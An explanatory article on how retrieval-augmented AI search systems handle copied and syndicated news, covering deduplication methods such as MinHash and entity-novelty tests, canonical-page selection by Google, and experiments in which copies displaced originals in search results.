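# When copies outrank originals in retrieval-augmented systems

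## Copies, originals and the path from web page to answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves passages from a document collection or the web and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer and usually links to the source pages. ChatGPT's search function, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot work this way, as do AI Overviews and AI Mode, the two Google Search features that write answers. Google fetches pages for both features with the same ranking systems that order its ordinary results.

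Many of the pages a retrieval-augmented system fetches are copies of one another. Newspapers print agency stories, portals republish articles under licence, other sites copy text without permission, and language models reword it at little cost. Five fetched pages may be five versions of the same report, and the system's design then determines, intentionally or not, which version supplies the answer and which one gets the link.

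The following example is invented, but the kinds of copying in it are real. A small-town newspaper reports that repairs to the public swimming pool will cost $2.4 million. On Monday the paper's feed delivers the story to a large news portal, which publishes it under licence at 6:00, half an hour before the paper's own page goes live. By noon a scraper, a site that republishes other people's articles, has copied the portal's page. On Tuesday the paper learns that the figure should have been $1.4 million and publishes a corrected article at a new address, but leaves the old page online. On Wednesday another site rewrites the scraped text with a language model and publishes it with a new headline, Wednesday's date and the wrong figure. On Thursday a resident asks a chatbot what the repairs will cost, and it answers $2.4 million, citing the portal.

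There are real examples of each of these paths. When Columbia University's Tow Center tested eight chatbots in February 2025 for the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News reprint of a USA Today article. Futurism, a technology news site, found ChatGPT regularly citing DNyuz, which copies and pastes stories from the New York Times and other publications. The AI company Nota ran 11 local news sites where the journalism institute Poynter (2026) found more than 70 stories that reused local reporters' work without credit. One of Nota's editors confirmed that he had run other outlets' articles through the company's AI tools and published the output under his own name.

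### From page to answer

The path begins with a crawler, a program that downloads pages for a search index. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to list what each crawler may fetch. If a site blocks OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, it can appear in ChatGPT's search answers only as a navigational link. If the newspaper that published the pool story blocks that crawler but the portal allows it, the answers will carry the newspaper's words under the portal's name. This happened to USA Today, which blocked ChatGPT's crawler while Yahoo News supplied its text. OpenAI also warns that robots.txt rules may not apply when a user's question sends ChatGPT directly to a page. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, the company can also get a blocked page's address from an outside search provider, and the Atlas browser may then show only the link and title.

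The next step is removing duplicates. According to Google's *What is canonicalization*, the company's web search indexer clusters pages whose main content is the same or very similar, marks the one it rates most complete and useful, and then crawls that page more often than the rest. In the pool case, the paper's original page, the portal's copy and the scrape all fall into one cluster. The corrected article probably joins them, because it differs only by a single digit and an editor's note. If the portal's page is chosen to represent the cluster, the correction disappears from view. Two Microsoft product managers warn similarly in Bing's *Does Duplicate Content Hurt SEO and AI Search Visibility?* that in AI search the page representing a group of near-duplicates may be outdated. The rewrite shares so little wording with the other versions that a system comparing word sequences can keep it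 as a separate document. Ordinary duplicate removal may therefore leave two versions of the pool story in the index, both with the wrong figure.

The system then splits each document by length or layout into passages, often of a few hundred words. In the corrected article, the note that an earlier version gave the wrong cost may end up in a different passage from the cost itself. On the portal, the line that credits the paper may be separated from every fact it covers. The rewrite has no credit line, so it loses nothing in this step.

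Indexing stores the passages so that a search can find them by their words or by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. Many systems use both. Identical paragraphs get identical embeddings, so copies can be told apart only by the surrounding text or by the address, publisher and date stored with them. Dates can be badly misleading. On 3 March 2026 a Nota site reported that Utah's legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care. The bill had passed two years earlier, and Poynter traced the text to a story that the Salt Lake City station KSL had published on 29 February 2024. An index that ranks newer pages higher would have placed the copy above the original.

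The retriever computes a score *s*(*q*, *p*) for the question *q* and each passage *p*, and returns the *k* passages that score highest. If *m* of those descend from a single article, the *k* passages have at most *k* − *m* + 1 origins. For example, ten passages that include six versions of the pool story have at most five origins. Some systems search more than once. Google uses "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches from one question, so the portal's copy may come back for one search and the rewrite for another. Where the ranking also uses links and clicks, copies split the signals that would have raised a single page, as Bing points out.

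A reranker reorders the candidates by processing the question together with each passage, which takes longer than the retriever's comparison but usually measures relevance better. It doesn't account for who gathered the facts unless the designers add that as a separate signal. If the question is about the cost of the repairs, a rewrite that opens with that cost can therefore rank above the original article, which opens with the council meeting.

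The versions appear together as evidence only during generation, when the language model receives the surviving passages in its prompt. Three passages that give $2.4 million look like a majority against one that gives $1.4 million, although all three repeat the same reporter's error.

The last step attaches the links. In some systems the model cites passages as it writes, while others search for pages that match the text. Google's models search for additional supporting pages while generating a response, according to an earlier version of Google's *AI features and your website*. A page found this way can support a sentence without being its source. Allowing a crawler to access a site does not guarantee that the site will get the link. MIT Technology Review allowed OpenAI's crawler, yet when CJR asked ChatGPT for the source of a quotation from the magazine, the chatbot cited Government Technology,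 a website that had syndicated the piece. Publishers have enough trouble with misattribution that Google's help page *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* includes advice on what to do about it.

### Kinds of copy

A copy is a text that repeats an earlier one. Copies differ in how much of the original wording they keep and, independently, in the route the text took.

Copies fall into three types by wording. A verbatim reprint keeps the full text. An edited reprint cuts part of it, typically the agency credit or the closing paragraphs. A rewrite keeps the content but changes the words. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), a study of how language models treat duplicated news, uses nearly the same division.

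Rewriting by machine is older than language models. For more than a decade, website owners have used "article spinners", programs that swap words for synonyms to hide where a text came from. Scientific American suspected that such a program had produced a garbled obituary of the basketball player Brandon Hunter on the MSN portal. The magazine traced the text to TalkBasket.net, a small specialist site, whose version closely resembled one from the celebrity news site TMZ.

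Rewrites also add and lose information. The Enfield Dispatch, a London local paper, complained that an AI-driven site was building stories from its articles and adding fake quotes and fake councillors. Another such site ran a story about a school in Enfield becoming apartments for seniors. The text had apparently come from a Connecticut daily and was about Enfield, Connecticut (Tameez, 2026, *A group of AI-generated local news websites*).

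The routes differ in who gives permission and in whose information the copy carries:

| Route | Who permits it | Whose information it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed syndication, including news-agency copy | The rights holder, by contract | The agency's or the first outlet's |
| Sharing within one owner's titles | The common owner | That of the title whose reporter did the work |
| Press release | The issuer, who wants it copied | The issuer's, often an interested party |
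| Unlicensed scrape | Nobody | That of whichever outlet the scraper copied |

Text copied by any route can be reworded to any degree. The last site in the pool story published a rewrite of an unlicensed scrape of a syndicated article. In a simpler case, Aspen Public Radio's site carries an NPR story, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), and the page's code contains a tag that marks NPR's address as the preferred one. Press releases are different because two papers that print the same release have not copied each other, and no news outlet holds the original.

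### Which page is the original?

"Original" can mean at least three things: the version that appeared first, the version that belongs to the author or the author's publisher, or the version with the latest corrections. For most articles, a single page fits all three descriptions, so the ambiguity seldom causes trouble.

In the pool story, the descriptions of an original fit different pages, so a system's promise to "cite the original" is ambiguous. The portal published first, by half an hour. The paper owns the article, so both of its pages are originals in the sense of ownership, and the portal's is not. Only the paper's second page is the latest corrected version. Anyone who wants to pay the right publisher needs to know the owner, while a resident who wants to know the cost of the pool needs the correction. A historian reconstructing how the error spread would start with the portal.

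Publication dates alone cannot show which figure is current either. The rewrite has the newest date but contains the superseded figure. A later date may mark a correction or only a later copy, and telling them apart requires comparing the contents.

The canonical version is the page that a system has chosen to represent a group of duplicates. Owners can state a preference, for instance with a tag like the one on Aspen Public Radio's page, but Google treats it as a hint and may choose another page. Google describes its criterion as which page serves searchers best, and does not mention authorship or which page came first. Google's *Fix canonicalization issues* lists a rare situation in which the algorithm selects an outside site that hosts the text without permission. The scraper's page could therefore become canonical for the pool story without being original in any sense. For news in particular,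 Google concedes that its automated systems can have difficulty identifying the original when many versions of an article exist.

### Similar, dependent, independent, true

Metales and colleagues distinguish four properties that affect how much weight a reader should give to agreement among several pages.

Textual similarity is overlap in wording, which a program can measure from the pages alone. Information dependence means that one report derives from another, or that both derive from a common source. Similar text often indicates dependence, but the two are different. Two unrelated articles can match closely because their pages carry the same paywall notice. The rewritten pool story shares few phrases with the paper's article but depends on it entirely.

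Reports are independent when their authors gathered the information separately. Reports can fail this test even if neither copies the other. For example, people at two websites could agree to claim that the pool will cost $5 million, then each write their own article without gathering any information. Metales and colleagues call this collusion, and comparing the articles will not necessarily expose it.

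A report can also be only partly independent. Suppose a second reporter reads the paper's story, then calls the council and gets the cost from its engineer. The second report depends on the paper for its subject but not for the cost. It is therefore more useful to label each claim than the whole article, since a single label will sometimes mark a copied claim as independent or an independent claim as copied.

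Whether a text is accurate is a separate question from whether it is a copy or was reported independently. A scraped copy of a correct article is still correct, and two reporters who count a crowd separately can both undercount it.

Separately gathered reports carry more weight as evidence than copies do, and elementary probability shows how much more. Suppose a reader puts the chance that a claim is true at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a report of it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. Three reports whose authors gathered their information separately, and whose errors are unrelated, multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises them to 27 to 4, or 87 percent. If two of the three pages are instead copies, on sites that would have republished the first report whether it was true or false,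 each copy multiplies the odds by one, and the reader should stay at 43 percent. A copy whose editor checked the claim before printing it counts for something in between, depending on how good the check was.

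## Detecting that one text is a copy of another

Exact hashing finds copies with the least computation. A program computes a checksum, a short number that depends on every character of a file, and two files with equal checksums are almost certainly identical. But changing a single character changes the checksum, so the method misses nearly every copy of the pool story. The portal adds a logo and a credit line, and the scraper adds adverts. Finding these copies requires a similarity measure that falls gradually as two texts diverge.

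### Shared runs of words

The usual measure compares short runs of words in two texts. *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997) defined it and applied it to more than 30 million pages from the AltaVista search engine. With a threshold of 50 percent overlap, 12.3 million of them fell into clusters of similar pages.

A shingle is a run of *w* consecutive words. Sliding a window of *w* words along a document *A* gives its set of shingles *S*(*A*). The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

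*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*S*(*A*) ∩ *S*(*B*)| / |*S*(*A*) ∪ *S*(*B*)|

With *w* = 3, the sentences "Repairs to the public pool will cost $2.4 million" and "Repairs to the public pool will cost $1.4 million" each have nine words and therefore seven shingles. They share five, from "repairs to the" to "pool will cost". The other two in each sentence contain the figure and differ, so there are 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 different shingles and *J* = 5/9, or 0.56. The rewrite "The town must pay $2.4 million to fix its public pool" has no run of three words in common with the first sentence, so *J* = 0 for that pair, even though the rewrite repeats the first sentence's claim and the $1.4 million sentence contradicts it.

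In a full article, one changed word matters much less because it affects at most *w* shingles. A 400-word article has 396 five-word shingles. If they are all distinct, correcting one figure replaces five of them, and the two versions score 391/401, or 0.98. A duplicate filter would therefore probably put the corrected pool article in the same cluster as the wrong one.

Cutting text has a larger effect. A reprint that keeps only the first 60 percent of an article scores about 0.6, even though it adds no new text. Broder also defined containment for such cases. It divides the number of shared shingles by the number in one document alone. The containment of the shortened reprint in the full article is 1.

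### Signatures and bands

A collection of 200,000 articles has almost 20 billion pairs, too many to compare shingle by shingle. MinHash, which builds on Broder's work, replaces each document's set of shingles with a short list of numbers, its signature. A hash function assigns every shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number that occurs in each document. When the shingles of two documents are combined into one set, each shingle in it is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents' minima match if the shingle with the smallest number occurs in both and differ if it occurs in only one. The probability of a match is therefore the share of the combined set that occurs in both documents, which is *J*.

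With 64 hash functions, a signature has 64 minima, and the fraction of positions where two signatures agree estimates *J*. Its standard error is √(*J*(1 − *J*)/64), or about 0.06 when *J* is 0.6.

Signatures make each comparison cheap but leave 20 billion comparisons to do. Banding avoids most of them. The program cuts every signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers, sorts the documents into buckets by the contents of each band, and compares only those that land in the same bucket at least once. For two documents with similarity *s*, the chance of agreeing on a whole band is *s*^*r*. The chance of failing in all *b* bands is (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability

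*P*(*s*) = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

Suppose a system uses 16 bands of four (*b* = 16, *r* = 4). At *s* = 0.81, a given band matches with probability 0.81⁴ = 0.43, so the chance that no band matches is 0.57¹⁶, or about one in 8,000. At *s* = 0.6, a given band matches with probability 0.13, and 89 percent of pairs become candidates. At *s* = 0.04, only about one pair in 24,000 does. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on the method, says the chance of becoming a candidate rises most steeply at roughly *s* = (1/*b*)^(1/*r*), which is 0.5 here.

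The pipeline in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which builds a collection of Somali web text, uses these bands and then computes the exact similarity of every candidate pair. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on a collection of old Polish texts, uses signatures of the same length but cuts them into eight bands of eight:

| Similarity *s* | Candidates with 16 bands of 4 | Candidates with 8 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99.99% | 81% |
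| 0.60 | 89% | 13% |
| 0.04 | 0.004% | practically none |

The Polish setting saves comparisons but misses 23 percent of the pairs that lie exactly at its own duplicate threshold of 0.8. Chance affects which pairs are detected near any threshold. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) used an Armenian text collection to compare two programs that follow the same recipe. The programs agreed on 99.2 percent of documents in a sample of 100,000. The clusters that only one program found had a median similarity of 0.62, below the recipe's threshold of 0.72.

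MinHash with banding is the de facto standard for removing duplicates from language models' training data, according to *SEDD* (2025). SimHash needs less storage. It gives each word or phrase on a page a weight and a 64-bit hash. For each of the 64 positions, it adds the weights of the words and phrases whose hash has a 1 there, subtracts the weights of those with a 0, and stores the sign of the total as one bit. The resulting 64 bits are the page's fingerprint, and similar pages have fingerprints that differ in few bits. In *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007) found that three differing bits was a reasonable limit for treating two pages as near-duplicates in a collection of eight billion web pages.

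### Copies among 200,000 news articles

In November 2026 Metales and colleagues used MinHash to measure copying between news outlets. They sampled 200,000 English articles at random from CC-News, a public collection of crawled news pages. The articles dated from 2017 to 2019 and came from 6,877 outlets. The detector split the first 2,000 characters of each article into five-word shingles, applied 64 hash functions, and matched articles from different outlets if their estimated similarity was at least 0.6. It linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9 percent, to a near-copy at another outlet.

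The real share is probably higher, because the sample holds only about 28 percent of the collection. If an article had just one copy elsewhere, that copy had about the same chance of being in the sample. The settings matter less. The share is 19.9 percent with a threshold of 0.5, 17.4 percent with a threshold of 0.7, and 19.4 percent when using the full text.

Linked pairs form copy chains. If *A* matches *B* and *B* matches *C*, all three belong to one chain, even if *A* and *C* do not match. This could merge unrelated articles, but in chains of three or more, 98 percent of the articles closely match the earliest one. Of the 12,243 chains, 7,550 span two outlets, 3,858 span three to five, 670 span six to ten, and 165 span 11 to 50. A single long chain can fill all ten places in a retriever's results.

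To find out why the texts matched, Metales and colleagues labelled 150 of the detected pairs. They classed 52 as news-agency copy, 40 as sharing between titles with the same owner, 22 as other syndication, eight as the same press release, and one as an aggregator's republication. The remaining 27 were false matches. An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two authors then labelled 100 pairs from the study without seeing the drafts, and agreed with each other every time on whether a pair was a real case of dependence.

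All 27 false matches came from boilerplate, such as login pages, paywall notices and report templates. Deleting every line that occurs in at least 20 articles removed 24 of them, but also seven real matches. The share of linked articles stayed at 18.9 percent, so boilerplate does not explain the result. *Finding Similar Items* describes another remedy, which builds each shingle from a very common word, such as "the" or "for", and the two words after it. News prose contains many more of these common words than adverts do, so most of a page's shingles come from the article.

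How much copying a detector finds also depends on the collection. The recipe in *From Zero to Hero* removed 22.4 percent of an Armenian collection as duplicates, but only 0.9 percent of a Russian one from the same crawler. The paper attributes the Armenian figure to the country's news outlets. Neither percentage can be compared directly with the 18.9 percent in CC-News, because that figure counts every article in a chain, including the earliest.

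### Edited reprints and rewrites

To measure what their detector misses, Metales and colleagues made copies of 200 articles. For the edited reprints, they removed the credit and dateline, dropped the first line and cut the last 30 percent, as newspapers often do with agency stories. The detector linked 92 percent of these to their originals, with a median similarity of 0.81. It helps that the detector uses only the first 2,000 characters, so cutting the end of a long article makes no difference.

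Phi4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, was asked to rewrite each story as a different newspaper would tell it, while keeping every fact, name and number. The detector linked none of its 200 rewrites to the originals, and their median similarity to the originals was 0.04. It also linked none of the 200 rewrites by Llama 3.2 or the 200 by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Looser settings would not solve this. With 64 bands of one number each, 93 percent of pairs at a similarity of 0.04 would become candidates, but so would 47 percent of pairs that share only one shingle in a hundred. The program would again have to compare a large part of the collection pair by pair.

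Plagiarism detection has the same weakness. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on scientific papers into which language models had inserted paraphrased paragraphs from other papers. A program that matches word sequences found 8 percent of the plagiarised text. A program that compares embeddings found 82 percent, but 42 percent of the text it flagged was not plagiarism, and on an older collection it found only 45 percent. The commercial tools Turnitin and PlagScan also often miss machine-paraphrased text, according to *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2026).

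Similarity can also fall below the threshold without any rewording. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) examined scanned US newspapers from 1920 to 1977, in which local editors had shortened agency stories and the scanning software had garbled words. Pairs of articles that came from the same original had an average five-word similarity of only 0.23.

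### Names and numbers that survive a rewrite

A rewriter changes the sentences but usually keeps the facts. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues noticed that language models rarely alter numbers, so for the following year's contest they included a simple detector that matches only numbers (*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, 2026). The entity-novelty test that Metales and colleagues propose for news extends this idea to names, dates and quotations.

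Let *o* be an earlier report and *r* a later one. *E*(*x*) is the set of people, places, organisations, dates, amounts and similar items that a program extracts from report *x*, along with its quotations. The novelty of the later report is the share of its items that the earlier one lacks:

*N*(*r* | *o*) = |*E*(*r*) \ *E*(*o*)| / |*E*(*r*)|

If *N* is below 0.4, the test flags the later report as a copy.

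Suppose the newspaper's pool story contains five items: Monday, the Town Council, Anna Reyes, 1968 and $2.4 million. The rewrite changes Monday to Wednesday and keeps the other four. One of its five items is new, so *N* = 0.2 and the test flags it as a copy. A reporter from the next town, who attended the same council meeting, mentions the Town Council, $2.4 million, an engineer named Paul Okafor, a building firm, 1,200 swimmers and September. Four of those six items are new, so *N* = 0.67 and the report counts as separate. The newspaper's correction, whose editor's note repeats the old figure, contains all five original items plus $1.4 million, so *N* = 1/6, or 0.17. Because the test compares items and not what the article states about them, it flags the correction as a copy even though it contradicts the original.

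Telling rewrites apart from independent reports of the same event is harder. For this, two of the authors labelled 250 pairs of articles with similar titles and little shared wording, published at most a day apart by different outlets. They agreed on 225 pairs, of which 100 were independent reports and 63 came from the same source. The test wrongly flagged one of the 100 independent pairs. It flagged 91 percent of the rewrites by phi4, 90 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81 percent of those by Llama 3.2.

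The table below compares the test with other measures on the phi4 rewrites. AUC is the probability that a measure rates a random rewrite as more copy-like than a random independent report, so guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns use a separate threshold for each measure, set to flag 5 percent of a mixed set of other articles. TF-IDF compares the words of two texts and gives rare words more weight.

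| Measure | AUC against the 100 independent pairs | Rewrites caught | Rewrites with invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities only | 0.99 | 91% | 78% |
| Entities and quotations | 0.98 | 91% | 68% |
| TF-IDF | 0.98 | 64% | 55% |
| Gemini embedding | 0.97 | 61% | 42% |
| GTE-large embedding | 0.94 | 75% | 63% |
| MPNet embedding | 0.87 | 46% | 47% |

The AUCs of TF-IDF and the Gemini embedding are statistically indistinguishable from that of the novelty test. TF-IDF probably does well for a related reason, since it gives more weight to rare words, and names and figures are among the rarest in an article. The entity measures are clearly better only when false alarms must stay low. Including quotations doesn't improve detection, and it makes detection worse when a rewriter invents some.

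An attacker who knows about the test can evade it by inventing details. When the researchers told phi4 to add three or four plausible names, numbers, places or quotations, the share of rewrites below the 0.4 threshold fell from 91 to 74 percent. In the pool example, three invented items would raise the rewrite's novelty from 1/5 to 4/8, so the rewrite would pass as a separate report.

Journalists' own adaptations are even harder to catch. The test flagged only 11 of the 63 same-source pairs, or 17 percent. A journalist who works from an agency story or a press release usually adds other names and figures, and the median novelty of these articles was 0.57, not far below the 0.68 of the independent ones. Some of the adaptations may well be partly independent. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30 percent of the same-source pairs but also flag five of the 100 independent pairs. The older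 method, five-word overlap, does better on these pairs, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.61 to 0.63 for the entity measures, because some journalists keep long passages of the source. A detector for news therefore needs both word overlap and entity measures.

### Similar meaning without copying

Embeddings can help find rewrites because they don't depend on shared wording, but two independent accounts of the same event can also get a high similarity score. Two reporters who sit through the same council meeting will both mention the pool, the vote and the cost, and the more accurate they are, the more their articles will agree.

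Metales and colleagues compared articles with their rewrites and with confirmed independent reports, using cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Depending on the model, the median similarity to the original article was 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports. A system that merges everything above a fixed similarity will therefore either miss many rewrites or discard independent reports as duplicates, and a discarded report may be the only real confirmation in the index.

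Translated copies pose the same problem, because they share almost no word sequences with their source. Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite the News*, used multilingual embeddings to compare English articles by the Slovenian Press Agency with reports from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. They found 8,432 pairs of similar sentences published on the same day. In 4,428 of them, the Slovenian article predated the foreign report's arrival at the agency, so it can't have been based on that report. That is close to the half we would expect if the sentences were similar only because the agencies covered the same events at similar hours. Many of the other 4,004 pairs are probably real reuse, since the Slovenian agency relies on foreign reports under exchange agreements, but similarity and timing are not enough to identify which ones.

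Training a model on examples of copying works better than relying on general similarity. Silcock and colleagues treated shortened or garbled versions of one newspaper article as copies, and different articles about the same story as separate. An embedding model trained on such examples scored 91.5 and hashing scored 73.7, where 100 means that the groupings of articles match the human labels perfectly. The newspapers contained no machine rewrites, so the result may not apply to such rewrites.

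Another approach measures how much one text helps to predict the other. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, have a language model compute the probability of a suspicious text *P*, once on its own and once with a possible source *S* in front of it. The gain is

*D*(*P* ← *S*) = log [*p*(*P* | *S*) / *p*(*P*)]

Stock phrases about a council meeting are easy to predict with or without *S*, so they add little evidence of copying. An unusual detail that also appears in *S* becomes much easier to predict with *S*, even if the sentence around it is new. On pairs from the 2025 plagiarism contest, the method found 97 percent of the copies, and 92 percent of the pairs it flagged were copies.

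The method flagged only 0.125 percent of pairs of news articles about the same event. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that a shared topic does not cause false matches. But articles about the same event often have a common source, as 63 of the 225 agreed pairs did in the study by Metales and colleagues, so the method may have missed some copies.

Running a language model on every pair of texts in a large index would be far too slow, so a faster search has to find the candidate pairs first. This search now works well, at least for scientific papers. In the 2026 contest, language models had merged two to four papers into each fake one, and the teams had to find the sources among 100,000 papers. The winning team searched with each sentence separately, combining word matching and embeddings. According to Greiner-Petter and colleagues, its top 100 results contained 96 percent of the sources.

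None of these scores shows which text is the copy. Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions. So is the total prediction gain if the model's probabilities are consistent, because *p*(*P* | *S*)/*p*(*P*) then equals *p*(*S* | *P*)/*p*(*S*) by Bayes' rule. The remaining evidence is the publication times, and in the pool story the portal's page is half an hour older than the newspaper's.

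## Choosing one version to stand for the rest

Once a search engine has grouped the versions of a text, it needs a rule for choosing the canonical one. The rule that Google's engineers published compares the pages' importance, as measured by the links that lead to them. It doesn't rely on the author or the date, which a scraper can change on its copy.

### The rule in Google's patent

In 2003 Google applied for a patent on a system that finds duplicates among newly crawled pages. *Representative document selection for a set of duplicate documents* (Dulitz, Verstak and colleagues, 2014), a later patent from the same application, describes how the system chooses one page to represent the duplicates. The patent doesn't prove that Google used exactly this design, but later descriptions by Google's engineers agree with it on the main points.

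The system computes a fingerprint of each page's content, a 64-bit number much like the checksum in exact hashing. Pages with the same fingerprint form an equivalence class and are treated as interchangeable. Each page also has a score that doesn't depend on the search query, such as PageRank, which is based on how many pages link to it and on the PageRank of those pages. The system has this score before it downloads the page, so the byline and date don't affect the score.

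Only one member of each class, the canonical page, goes into the index. The first page to arrive with a new fingerprint becomes canonical by default. Other members can challenge it when they arrive or when their scores change. If the canonical page has the score *I* (for incumbent) and its strongest challenger has the score *C*, the challenger takes over only if it wins by both a difference and a ratio:

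*C* − *I* > *a*  and  *C* / *I* > *m*

The patent does not set values for the thresholds *a* and *m*, so the table uses *a* = 5 and *m* = 1.2. The first pair of scores comes from the patent's example of a canonical page that scores lower than a rival. The other pairs are invented.

| Incumbent | Challenger | Difference | Ratio | Canonical page afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 50 | 2 | 1.04 | Incumbent |
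| 48 | 60 | 12 | 1.25 | Challenger |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 1.75 | Incumbent |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 1.13 | Incumbent |

If the crawler reaches the newspaper's pool story first and gives it 48, a portal copy with 50 does not replace it, but a copy with 60 passes both tests and does. The last two rows show why there are two tests. A tiny difference can produce a large ratio when pages have few links, and a large difference can produce a small ratio when they have many. With these thresholds, the difference test is harder to pass when the incumbent is below 25, and the ratio test is harder when it is above 25.

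Engineers call this kind of rule hysteresis, because the outcome depends on what came before. To displace the newspaper, the portal had to score more than 48 × 1.2 = 57.6. To regain its place, the newspaper would have to score more than 60 × 1.2 = 72. When the scores are close, the page crawled first stays canonical. In the pool story, the crawler may well have found the portal's earlier page first, in which case a portal page scoring 48 would stay canonical against a newspaper page scoring 50.

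Dulitz and colleagues want few replacements because each one adds a page to the index and changes the results that searchers see. To save space, the system also limits how many members of a class it stores. If the limit is four and four copies score higher than the original, the system drops the original from its list.

### Links to the losers count for the winner

Peng and Dabek (2010), in *Large-scale Incremental Processing Using Distributed Transactions and Notifications*, describe Percolator, the software that Google used to begin updating its web index continuously instead of in large batches. In their simpler version of the rule, which has no thresholds, the address with the highest PageRank represents the content. Their sample code, which only illustrates how to program the system, makes the first address with a given content canonical and ignores every later copy.

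The paper also describes link inversion, which collects the links that lead to each page along with their anchor text, the words a reader clicks on. A search engine needs this step because a page contains only the links that lead away from it. If a link leads to a duplicate, Google's system forwards it to the duplicate with the highest PageRank.

Suppose 40 sites link to the newspaper's pool story and 100 link to the portal's copy. One of the 40 is a local blog whose link text is "what the pool repairs will cost". If the index treats the portal's page as canonical, it assigns that page all 140 links and the blog's link text. Anyone who searches for those words is then more likely to find the portal's copy, although the blogger linked to the newspaper.

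Google (2008) told website owners that it consolidates properties such as "link popularity" onto the address that represents a cluster of duplicate pages. This helps an owner whose site shows one article at three addresses, because links to the article would otherwise be split among them. When the addresses belong to different owners, consolidation gives one owner the benefit of links to another's page.

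It also makes a reversal less likely. People link to pages they find through search, so the canonical page probably keeps gaining links while the hidden one gains few. The newspaper's page could still become canonical under the patent's rule, because the system stores a separate score for each address it has on record.

### Copies that displaced their originals

Dan Petrovic of the search marketing agency DEJAN read Peng and Dabek's paper and tried to get copies chosen over their originals. In October 2012 he began copying four pages, with their owners' permission, to new subdomains of his own site. His account, *How I Hijacked Rand Fishkin's Blog*, describes four different outcomes.

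The first page belonged to MarketBizz, a Dutch agency. Petrovic copied its code and images, linked to the copy from his blog and recommended it on Google+, Google's social network at the time. Four days later, the copy had replaced the original in search results. A search for a sentence from the page returned only the copy, and a search for the original's address also returned the copy.

The second site, Dumb SEO Questions, lost its place within two days, despite markup that linked it to its author's Google profile. A search for the site's name still found the original. When Petrovic searched for two sentences from the site, one search returned the original and the other returned the copy.

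The page from ShopSafe, an Australian shopping site, had a canonical tag, which Petrovic removed from the copy. The copy ranked above the original for a few days but never replaced it in the index, and the original then recovered. Petrovic had withdrawn the copy's Google+ recommendations in the meantime, so it is unclear whether the tag helped the original.

The fourth page was the blog of Rand Fishkin, a well-known search marketer, which had many more links than the others. Petrovic's copy did not replace the blog in the index. It came first in searches for Fishkin's name and for one of his articles, but only in Australia, possibly because the copy had an Australian address. Petrovic had also edited more of the code this time, so the differences between the pages, as well as the blog's links, could explain the failure. The copy still showed 18 Google+ recommendations that belonged to the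 original, which suggests that Google pooled such signals even when a copy had not replaced the original.

Google reacted by sending a notice about "copied content" and removing the copies from its index, according to Search Engine Land's *Hijacking Google Search Results With Duplicate Content*.

In 2017 the British software company and marketing agency Screaming Frog copied Google's PDF starter guide to search engine optimisation, uploaded the copy to its own website and asked Google to index it. A week later, Google was treating the copy as the canonical version. In the United States the copy ranked fourth for "search engine optimization", a search for which the company had previously been outside the top 50. Over four days, Google recorded nearly 800,000 appearances of the copy in search results. Dan Sharp, a co-founder of the company, gives these details in Search Engine Land's *How we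 hijacked Google's SEO guide search rankings*.

A newly uploaded PDF would hardly rise that far on its own links. Google's guide had links from about 2,100 domains, so the jump fits Peng and Dabek's description of link forwarding. But the original wasn't in the index when the experiment began. Google had placed the file behind a temporary redirect to another domain, and neither address appeared in searches. Copies on other sites were already taking turns appearing in its place. Screaming Frog's copy therefore beat only other copies, and the experiment doesn't show that it could have beaten a properly indexed original.

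Google's guide was back in the index about two days after Screaming Frog's tweets about the test drew attention, and Google had added a canonical tag to it. Both versions ranked for several days, often with the copy above the original, until the copy disappeared from the results.

The experiments show that a copy on another domain could replace its original within days, even with a later date and a different owner. They covered only five pages, which is too few to tell how often this happens, and had no matched pages without the links or the tags for comparison.

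### What Google and Bing advise now

Gary Illyes of Google described the process in a podcast covered by Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes Deep On Dupe Detection & Canonicalization* (2020). Google removes menus and footers and computes several checksums of the main text, so it can catch near-duplicates that the patent's single fingerprint could miss. Instead of relying on one score to choose a version, it now weighs more than 20 signals, including PageRank, redirects, canonical tags and whether the page uses a secure connection. Machine learning sets the weights because engineers who adjusted one by hand kept disrupting the others.

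In December 2024, Allan Scott, who works on duplicates at Google, estimated that the company used about 40 signals to choose a canonical page (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Has 40 Signals For Canonicalization* (2024)). When a redirect and a canonical tag point to different pages, the system looks at other signals, such as PageRank, which used to decide the choice and is now one of many factors.

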